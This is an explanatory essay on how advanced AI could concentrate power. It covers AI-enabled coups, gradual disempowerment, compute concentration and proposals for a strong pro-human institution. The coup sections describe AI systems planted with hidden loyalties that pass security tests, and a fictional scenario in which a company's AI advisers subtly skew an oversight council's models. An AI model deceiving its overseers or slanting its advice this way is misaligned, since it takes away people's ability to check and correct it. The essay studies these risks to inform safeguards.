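# Concentration of power from advanced AI and the case for a strong institution to keep humans in charge

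## What concentration of power means and what an institution would have to do

Concentration of power from advanced AI is the prospect that AI will leave the important decisions about how societies run to very few people, or to no one. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and employees to produce the wealth that taxes draw on. Because these people could refuse, they had some power over their rulers. If AI can do their work, rulers may no longer depend on the people they rule.

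One answer is to build a pro-human institution, a body whose task is to keep people in general, rather than machines or a small group, in charge of consequential decisions. Candidates include elected governments, international authorities, company trusts and citizens' assemblies. The chief difficulty is that any of them would need a good deal of power to do the job.

### The old dependence

Power is already uneven. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. The profile argues that democratic governments look after their citizens partly out of self-interest, because happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely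 to rebel. Automation could remove this incentive if AI companies came to supply the vast majority of a government's revenue. Elections might continue, but AI could advance so fast within one electoral cycle that the vote had little influence.

Leaders of large undertakings of every kind have had to convince their workforce that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. An AI workforce would remove the need to convince workers, provided that someone had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what the people directing it intend. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which one person has millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Such systems would be far better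 than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

The claim is only that rulers' past dependence on their people made bad government harder to sustain. It never guaranteed decent government, since six billion people live without free elections.

### Losing power to people and losing it to machines

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives. That influence could pass to machines if AI systems pursue their own goals and take control, or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. It could also pass to a small group of people if the systems work exactly as their owners wish. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, includes cases in which the technology behaves as its operators intend. Better alignment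 would make a machine takeover less likely, but it would also give operators a more dependable tool.

A remedy for one loss can therefore worsen the other. The best example is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Rival projects have a reason to hurry and neglect safety, which raises the risk that AI takes over. Merging them would end the race among Western developers. But the merged project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, less incentive to sell its best systems to others, and closer ties to the US government. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose malpractice. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that this concentration of power would make the merger do more harm than good. It is also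 unsure that merging would improve safety, since China might speed up in response.

Neither concentrating AI nor distributing it widely is automatically safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that if powerful capabilities are widely distributed, it is unclear whether anyone could monitor and govern them.

Still, the trade-off does not always hold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) grants that a government can strengthen its control at the people's expense, for instance by restricting speech, but argues that control is not always zero-sum, because several parties can lose it at once. A ruler who replaces officials with AI systems that nobody in the government understands may weaken both the public's position and the ruler's own. Some safeguards also serve both purposes. 80,000 Hours favours alignment audits, which examine an AI system's actual goals, as a guard against people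 who secretly train AI to serve themselves. The same audits could catch harmful goals that nobody intended.

### What counts as extreme

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the researchers Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. They define extreme power concentration as a situation in which AI lets a single actor or small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

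The definition has three components, and a case must satisfy all of them.

- *AI-enabled acquisition.* An actor gains power through AI. It may have better models than anyone else, because of a slowly growing lead, a sudden jump in capability, or a theft. It may control the hardware. Or it may combine ordinary access to AI with some other advantage, as when a government adds AI to an existing security apparatus. A developer could even offer its systems to everyone and still capture nearly all the economic benefit.
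- *Disempowerment of the majority.* The actor uses that power against others. The means may be political (a coup, or the capture of public bodies), economic (the loss of income from labour), military, or epistemic, which here means control over what people know and believe.
- *Entrenchment.* The usual routes to a change of leadership close. Leaders no longer need a coalition of generals, senior officials or board members who could turn on them. People can no longer withhold their labour to any effect. Rival states or firms fall too far behind to mount a challenge, and values built into AI systems outlive the people who chose them. Writers on the subject call the result lock-in: one set of rulers or values becomes so secure that later change is very unlikely.

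This is a high bar. A firm that grows enormously rich without reducing anyone else's say does not meet it, and neither does a brutal regime that falls after ten years. Stead and Hobbs mean a majority of people worldwide, so a dictatorship in one country, even a very powerful one, would not meet it by itself. 80,000 Hours similarly says that a few people who seize one government may still be far from making all the important decisions. Anyone predicting the extreme outcome therefore has a lot to explain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* insists that they explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

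### Power over people and power to do things

Part of that explanation depends on an ambiguity in the word "power". In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach has it, deciding how each player trains and who plays where, but an honourable coach uses it with the team's consent and for the team's good, so the players are no worse off. Power-to is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to through the resulting wealth, and patients gain it through better health.

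Because power-to differs from power over others, AI systems could gain power without people losing any. When one party gains illegitimate power over others, those others lose power. But the power that AI systems have a general reason to seek is power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing. An argument that people will lose power because AI systems gain it therefore has to show either that AI would acquire its power by depriving others, say by taking scarce resources, or that it would use the power against them afterwards. Bales thinks both are possible, but concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such strength is speculative. The paper concerns AI takeover, but the same point applies to companies. A firm that trains a better model has gained power-to, but this alone doesn't show that the public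 has lost anything.

Bales also distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power-over. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a decent day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the course of civilisation. Under this last definition, a world run by one human dictator is not disenfranchised, because a human still controls its course. An institution committed only to keeping humans in control could therefore meet that commitment by installing a dictator. The words "people in general" in the definition of a pro-human institution are meant to rule that out.

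### How concentrated AI is now

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is the easiest part of AI power to measure. In the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, according to Stead and Hobbs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The market analysts Counterpoint Research estimate that TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, while Samsung came second with 6%. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73%, close to the 72.5% estimate from the firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

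The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the largest share, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds. If both estimates were right, Meta and Oracle would hold less than 5% between them, which is hard to reconcile with the size of Meta's fleet. Epoch's figure is safer to use because its data and method are published.

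None of these shares is fixed. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both released devices built on 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, before TSMC did, though TSMC's overall share has kept rising since. According to the October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. Ownership figures for the end of 2025 therefore describe a much smaller stock than exists now.

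Figures on chip ownership indicate where political pressure could work. A company that controls infrastructure on which governments and industries depend can try to dictate terms, and a government that controls the company can do the same. The figures do not show who decides how AI behaves, because a chip's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI believes that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. Google and Meta use some of it to select the posts and advertisements that people see, which is a different kind of influence. The national totals also need careful interpretation, because the Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*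 covers companies based in China rather than the Chinese state, and leaves out smuggled chips.

A better measure would have to cover more than resources. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists two common mistakes in measuring power, which are reducing it to resources such as money and treating it as one-dimensional. The paper proposes an index that would track the bases of an actor's power, the means of using it, its scope and its degree, for groups such as technology companies, governments and civil society. It also counts two forms of power that market shares don't capture: keeping a question off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they accept a decision as natural. The index has not yet been built. The paper completes the first step of a ten-step procedure for building such measures, a theoretical framework, and leaves the choice of indicators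 to later consultation with experts. There is currently no agreed measure of how much power AI has shifted, or to whom.

### The case for a strong institution

The case for a strong institution is scattered over many authors, few of whom would sign all of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI weakens the checks that came from rulers' need for other people's work and cooperation.
2. Citizens, companies and states acting separately cannot restore those checks.
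3. So keeping people in charge requires a body able to compel companies and states.

Premise 1 comes from Stead and Hobbs and from 80,000 Hours. Premise 2 rests largely on competition, because a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not, whatever their intentions. Alex Chalmers, who favours decentralisation, also supports premise 2, arguing, as summarised by Belshaw in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, that dispersed power works only inside a framework that can coordinate local actors, set boundaries and step in when things go wrong. This argument supports a body that oversees AI developers, but such a body need not own them. Opinions differ widely on what kind of body step 3 calls for. *All Watched Over* (2026) reports a view that safety requires control by a government, by a "safety conscious" lab, or by the aligned AI itself. Of these three, only a government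 could be accountable to voters, and some governments are not.

Premise 1 could be wrong, because power might stay dispersed by default. 80,000 Hours concedes that strong commercial competition could give everyone access to ever better models, that a leading developer's advantage might fade, and that AI could make direct democracy more practical. *All Watched Over* adds that forecasts about labour and capital may rest on concepts that stop making sense, since goods have value partly because other people value them, and AI will change what people value in ways that are hard to predict.

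One objection to Premise 2 is that ordinary regulation may be enough. Forethought thinks it fairly feasible for governments to curb the bad effects of racing among Western projects, and notes that competitors also scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety work to look more responsible. But this objection depends on a state strong enough to regulate, so it is more an objection to a new, centralised body than to compulsion.

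The most serious objection is to step 3, because a strong body may not stay within its bounds even if it is necessary. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project to build AI from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power, and says it has seen no plan that comes close to answering this. A body that only inspects and forbids would be less dangerous, since it would command no AI workforce, but it would also find it harder to enforce its rulings against those who did.

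80,000 Hours also lists two objections to the aim of preventing concentrated power. Concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI, and the future might turn out all right even under a few rulers. Someone persuaded by either objection could accept every factual claim above and still not want the institution.

### Four tests for an institution

Proposals for such a body differ so much in form that comparing them requires common questions. Four follow from the argument so far:

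- *Strength:* whom can it compel?
- *Accountability:* who can remove its leaders?
- *Representation:* whose interests count in its decisions?
- *Limits:* what stops it from abusing its power?

The strength test follows from step 3, and a body that can only advise fails it. Kim and colleagues understand accountability broadly, as a continuing relationship in which others can demand reasons, challenge decisions and bring about reform. The accountability test here is deliberately narrower. It covers only whether a power of removal exists, because anyone can look that up, whereas reasons are easy to give. Representation, which distinguishes the honourable coach from the dominating one, is a separate test because shareholders may be able to dismiss a board that ignores everyone else.

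The strength of a limit on an institution depends on what holds it in place. Forethought observes that checks written into a single project would be a matter of policy, and easier to undo than the pressure rival projects exert by trying to survive. A charter that the institution's own board can amend is a weaker limit than a court, legislature or competitor it does not control, as long as the institution lacks the means to overpower them.

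## How a small group could use AI to seize power

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group. Plotters, like rulers, have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and civil servants to keep the state running afterward. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do this work instead, so the plotters would have far fewer people to win over.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar focus on AI systems that outperform top human experts in the skills most useful for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters already hold high positions: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They also think a coup using these systems could happen even in an established democracy.

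### Why coups have needed many people

80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Democracies do sometimes decay into dictatorships, but this is also rare. A would-be dictator has to find many officers and officials willing to break the law, and approaching any of them risks exposure.

A coup can succeed with few active participants. In several historical cases, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. But these coups could have failed if enough of the other soldiers had chosen to intervene.

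Forethought identifies three risk factors that would make such choices matter less. Leaders could have AI workforces that obey only them, someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves.

### AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders

An order to arrest a parliament passes through many people, and each can object that it is unlawful. Autonomous weapons, drones and robots that fully replace soldiers would refuse such an order only if their developers had trained them to. Forethought calls an AI workforce "singularly loyal" when it serves only an institution's leaders.

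A head of state could press for military AI systems to put the leader's commands first, whatever the law required. Forethought expects armed forces to be careful about fully autonomous systems, but fears that competition will rush them into using such systems without adequate safeguards. Some plotters might not need influence over how these systems are trained. According to 80,000 Hours, a company or country with a strong lead in cyber offence could hack into many military systems at once and disable them or use them to stage a coup.

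A leader could use loyal AI systems in civilian government to seize power without weapons. These systems could greatly extend surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and could help the leader target political opponents. A human official ordered to draw up a list of opponents might leak the order to a newspaper, whereas a singularly loyal AI system would produce the list. The result could be an executive coup, in which someone who already holds office throws off the legal limits on it.

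After either kind of coup, strikes and civil disobedience would have little effect, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup, and would then be unusually hard to remove.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law and the public while it advances the interests of one person or group. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, though the scale could be much larger because a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems.

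Government officials or foreign adversaries might plant such loyalties, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk. Suppose a chief executive has already replaced the company's engineers with AI loyal only to them. The executive could direct this workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal too, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to the systems it designs, without anyone else needing to know. Eventually the armed forces might buy robots with this hidden loyalty that pass every security test and later carry out a coup.

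The tests may be more likely to catch the loyalty if the tester has better AI than the developer. 80,000 Hours suggests that detection would be hardest if one company had much more sophisticated AI than everyone else and only a few people had access to it.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Exclusive access to an AI system is dangerous if nobody else has anything comparable, even when the system has no special loyalty and just does what its user asks. Forethought describes senior people in an AI project or a government who alone can use superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence. They could use these abilities to increase their power until they could stage a coup.

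Companies already use some models they have not released, and 80,000 Hours expects access to narrow further if the best systems become more dangerous or the market less competitive. A company that withholds a model because criminals could misuse it may be acting responsibly, but it also gives its own leaders exclusive access.

In the extreme case, which 80,000 Hours calls overwhelming cognitive advantage, a group has so much more skilled AI labour than anyone else that it can persuade others to cede power, or quickly build a secret military force. This would probably require a large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a feedback loop and capabilities rise very fast. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this sounds like science fiction. A coup using military robots would require less, because a head of state who already commands the robots would not need an AI advantage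 over other groups.

### How an oversight council could fail

The risk factors can reinforce one another. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented scenario that is especially relevant to anyone who hopes a strong institution will solve the problem.

In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by consolidating all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

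By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox that would put 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems under one owner. The council's economic models predict that if the merger is blocked, China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, so the proposal is dropped. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour its interests, but less advanced systems cannot detect this. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council, but they do not need to because their systems already shape every major decision.

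Three seats could not outvote the other six, but Apex prevailed because it supplied the tools the other members used to understand the world. The story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it illustrates why a real council should not depend on a company it supervises to supply its AI.

### Rules, technical enforcement and rival powers

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguard. The first is rules on the legitimate use of AI. AI projects would adopt rules against misuse, and governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI. The report includes draft rules for military work, cyber operations, AI research and general strategic work, and discusses how to handle ambiguous cases. Without such rules, an engineer who receives a suspicious request from a superior can object only on the basis of personal opinion.

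A rule achieves little if the person it restrains can ignore it, so Forethought also wants technical enforcement, including audits for secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours suggests that developers could also train AI to follow the law, which would restore something like the soldier's ability to refuse. They could probe the documents that specify a model's behavior to check that the model would not help with a power grab. It also suggests better information security, which would make it harder to tamper with a model during development.

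The people these measures are meant to restrain could undo them. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Law-following AI protects the public only while the law does, and a leader who controls the legislature could change the law first.

For this reason, the most important proposals empower several actors to check one another. Forethought recommends that AI projects share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments supervise these projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one provider's systems had a hidden loyalty, they would then make up only part of the state's forces. 80,000 Hours recommends giving the public access to the best capabilities whenever this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors.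 It also favours stronger protection for whistleblowers, and contracts between governments and laboratories that keep any one party from gaining too much influence.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It adds that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. A party that already had a decisive lead would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

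An independent rival company is harder for a plotter to get rid of than a written rule, but it is also harder for a government to create, because an order can't make a second company's AI as good as the first's.

### How likely a seizure is

Most of this literature describes mechanisms without saying how probable they are, but *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Such control would be far harder to achieve than a coup in one country. The analysis, by the pseudonymous author nonplus, appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November.

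However, Forethought's summary of the 2025 report suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI, and expand from there.

More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. No coup is necessary here, because the autocrat already rules and needs only to extend that rule abroad.
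- The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company, combining the authority of the state with the company's technology.

Routes that involve only an AI company's leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. If these proportions are approximately right, a pro-human institution that regulated companies but not governments would miss most of the danger.

The 23% depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence arrives this century, and that someone solves alignment. To find out how much this path adds to the overall risk, one has to multiply by the chance that both assumptions hold:

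contribution = 23% × (chance that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved)

If that chance is 50%, the path contributes 11.5 percentage points.

| Chance that both assumptions hold | All routes | Company leaders alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.75 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 11.5 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 17.25 points | 6 points |

Two people who agree on the 23% can therefore disagree widely about the danger. The 11.5% is also only part of the probability of rule by a tiny group, because the calculation leaves out worlds where the assumptions fail. For example, a few people might entrench themselves with AI that falls short of superintelligence.

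All these numbers rest largely on the judgement of one author, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and says that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can show which assumptions matter most and keep the estimates consistent, but it adds no evidence beyond what went into its inputs. There is also no record of comparable events to check the estimates against.

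### Whether a company could overpower a state

The company routes score low because a company has to get past its own government. According to nonplus, the government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives reasons to doubt both points.

Cotra first argues that societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and repair security flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect high-speed fraud, and armies may need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI. This dependence is tolerable as long as several suppliers offer systems of similar quality, as they did in June 2026, when Cotra judged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be within a few months of one another.

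However, a lead of a few months might not stay small, because the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose a system's capability, on some measure, doubles once a year. A company three months ahead then has a system about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month instead, the leader's system is eight times as capable. That system might be so strong that neither human institutions nor any other AI could defend against it, and the public would have to rely on the company's own systems for protection from them.

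Cotra describes two ways the company could exploit this position. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company's values or its chief executive, then sell that AI to the police and the armed forces. The government would still have soldiers and courts, but it could not trust the systems they relied on. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. In that case, the government might not see the danger until late.

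The disagreement is mostly about timing. A government can stop a company if it acts early, because the company's staff, offices and data centres are within reach of the law, but it may not be able to if it waits until its army depends on the company. If progress is gradual, officials will have years to notice and respond, and nonplus's low figure looks reasonable. If progress is very fast, Cotra's argument becomes much stronger. Buying from several providers, as Forethought recommends, would not help much then, because the second-best system would be far too weak to check the best.

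Even a successful intervention could leave power concentrated. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch would control the goals frontier systems are trained to pursue and when developers may release them. This fits nonplus's view that most of the risk involves heads of government. Disputes between the US government and AI companies in 2026 have made government control of AI a practical question.

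Cotra proposes two remedies. The first would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, which would end exclusive access. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify both, and it would need the power to inspect a company without its consent. The sales rule could give more people access to dangerous capabilities, so it would need an exception for the most dangerous models, but a company seeking exclusive access would ask for that exception.

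Another possibility is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra objects that a tighter race leaves developers less time for safety work, and that nobody knows how to arrange such a balance precisely.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

If competition maintained the balance, no one would have to arrange it. Whether it would depends largely on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Water supply is the standard example, since a second set of pipes in every street would be wasteful. AI is similar in one respect, because training a frontier model is very expensive and running another copy is comparatively cheap, so the firm with the most customers can spread its training costs most thinly.

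The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reject the idea in their November 2025 paper *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more guarded about who will profit. In *How to Count AIs*, they see a good chance that, as things stand, the returns from automating work will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. But they say this is not guaranteed, because it depends on elasticities in several markets, meaning how strongly buyers or sellers respond to a change in price. If customers readily switch to a rival model when one developer raises its price, for instance, much of the gain will pass from developers to users.

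The evidence on developers so far favours Goldstein and Salib. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, which would be surprising if the market were collapsing into one firm. Further up the supply chain, however, Nvidia and TSMC dominate their markets, as the figures from Stead and Hobbs show. High shares alone do not prove a natural monopoly, since they may reflect a technical lead that rivals will eventually close, but they do show that developers can compete with each other even when their suppliers are heavily concentrated.

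Even if Goldstein and Salib are right, their claim answers only part of the worry. It concerns the costs of supplying a market, while the company in Cotra's scenario pulls ahead because its AI improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up. Even a temporary lead could last long enough for a coup. Competition between companies also doesn't restrain a head of government who wants personally loyal robots.

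A lasting monopoly could also bring political power without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes a company or country that "outgrows the world" by growing faster than everyone else until it owns over 99% of all resources. An actor that began with 1% of the world economy and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would still need about 40 years to reach 99%. Much faster growth would shorten this, but 80,000 Hours lists many complications.

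Arbel and colleagues argue that people can counter concentrated wealth through politics, because they will still be able to vote to tax and redistribute the gains from AI and to keep AI out of critical sectors. This is a fair reply to worries about inequality, but it does not help against a coup, which would take away the vote this remedy relies on.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

According to 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar wrote its profile and co-wrote the Forethought report, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. But the profile does include five arguments against working on the problem, with replies.

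Power may remain distributed by default. AI might never become very good at persuasion or at AI research, in which case no developer could gain a decisive lead. People who have power today, including voters and the media, will fight to keep it, and ordinary regulation might be enough to stop a takeover. Fear of misaligned AI might also deter plotters, since their own systems could turn on them.

80,000 Hours agrees that extreme concentration is far from certain but thinks it likely enough to be very concerning. Hadshar adds in an interview with Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work in a world where vast AI workforces can get around them. This reply is strongest against the argument from regulation. It is weaker against the claim that capabilities will level off, which only further progress can settle. Solving alignment would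 remove plotters' fear of their own AI, which is one reason why nonplus's estimate, which assumes solved alignment, should not be read as a forecast for every possible future.

A second argument is that power may become concentrated, but that this would have benefits. If one country held all the power, the race between developers would end, great-power war would no longer be a risk, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international coordination and technical work could reduce these risks without a dictatorship, and that the struggle to become the sole power could make everyone more reckless. It does not claim to know whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks on balance.

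80,000 Hours is not convinced that life under a few rulers would be tolerable, even though AI might make powerless people rich. Those willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and unchecked rulers have committed some of the worst atrocities in history. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to silence or torture their critics, but their security would also remove any reason to look after the public, so people's welfare would depend on the rulers' character. Even kind rulers might impose moral mistakes permanently, as the Romans or the Victorians would have done if their views had become fixed policy.

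Attempts to prevent concentration could also backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize it before the others do. Government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official. Because of this danger, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly. It prefers measures that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as transparency requirements and alignment audits. This may be the most important of the five arguments for the design of an institution, because it applies to well-meant oversight as much as to deliberate plots.

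Finally, the problem might be too hard to solve. If an intelligence explosion gave one developer vastly superior AI, that developer alone might decide what happened next, and the people best placed to intervene might be those who stood to gain. 80,000 Hours replies that few people have tried. It knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It also argues that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most of today's powerful people, who could lose out to a rival.

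A shared interest helps only if people can recognise the threat in time to act together. According to 80,000 Hours, they might not, because developers may work in secret, events may move too fast to follow, or the AI advisers people rely on may favour the companies that built them.

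## How people could lose influence without a coup

Most people could lose their influence over society without anyone trying to take it from them, a process called gradual disempowerment. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with AI because a competitor has done so and now lends more cheaply. A newspaper then replaces its writers, and a tax office replaces its inspectors. Each decision may be lawful and sensible, and the AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask. But as these decisions add up, people have fewer ways to make anyone listen to them.

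*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) made the case for this danger, and a version later appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its argument has six steps, and the last is much easier to dispute than the first.

### How institutions came to serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want. They don't say that these systems are just or that they satisfy everyone.

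The second step is that the systems behave this way because people influence them. Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people's labour and thought, which gives people influence that nobody planned. A customer can buy coffee in a city because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and can pay for it because somebody else needs the customer's work. None of them has to care about the others. This unplanned influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

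If AI takes over the work, people lose influence both as workers and as consumers. Strikes lose their force, and boycotts have no effect if the boycotters have no money to spend. Even the worst governments in history relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could end that reliance and remove the limit it placed on how badly people could be treated.

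Fourth, AI could follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Markets have no built-in ethics, and human trafficking persists because people pay for it. An industry that harms the public has to find people willing to work in it, but it could easily hire competent AI workers.

The fifth step is that the economy, culture and the state depend on one another, so a loss of human influence in one spreads to the others. The sixth is that people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Eventually they might not even be able to secure food and shelter.

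There is a large gap between the third step and the sixth, so someone can accept that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power and still doubt that humanity will permanently lose its influence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it loses its influence and has no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence alone is not enough. People in rich countries depend completely on electricity, for example, but can still regulate the companies that supply it.

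### Why employers would hand over the work

Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both, which would leave workers without a more complex job to move up to.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on employers to use AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas each new doctor or engineer needs years of training. Employers must also pay human workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and meet safety standards, and few equivalent costs apply to AI.

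Expectations can speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon translate perfectly may decide not to study languages, and a firm may stop training junior translators. This leaves fewer good human translators, so people need AI more even if it is still imperfect.

People could end up disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. They might live on investments or government payments while companies build vast computing facilities for purposes that people don't care about. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

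Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice because economic growth would be strong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and income measures only part of that ability. For example, a town could be rich and still be unable to stop a data centre from taking its water.

### What happens to labour's share

How far workers' share of income falls depends mostly on how easily AI can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *s*. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, firms increase the amount of AI they use per worker by about *s*%. The higher *s* is, the more easily firms can replace workers with AI instead of needing both.

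In a standard model, *s* is constant and each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. If *K* is the amount of AI capital and *L* the amount of labour, then:

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

labour's share = 1 ÷ (1 + capital income ÷ labour income)

Here *c* is a constant, set to 1 in this example. K/L starts at 1, so capital and labour each receive 50%. K/L then rises to 100.

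- If *s* is 2, the exponent is ½. Capital income becomes √100 = 10 times labour income, and labour's share falls to 1/11, or about 9%.
- If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1. Capital income becomes 1/100 of labour income, and labour's share rises to about 99%.

The same growth in AI therefore has opposite effects depending on whether AI needs human workers. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains the low-*s* case with oases in a desert. Their owners earn a great deal while water is scarce, but if they all dig new oases, the price of water falls by more than the supply rises, and their total income shrinks. Similarly, AI that needs human workers would become cheap as it became plentiful, and the workers would become the scarce input. If AI can do without them, its growth no longer makes them scarce in this way.

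The model also gives total output and total wages. The table below assumes the number of workers stays fixed while AI capital grows a hundredfold.

| Elasticity *s* | Labour's final share | Output grows to | Total wages grow to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 9% | 30 times | 5.5 times |
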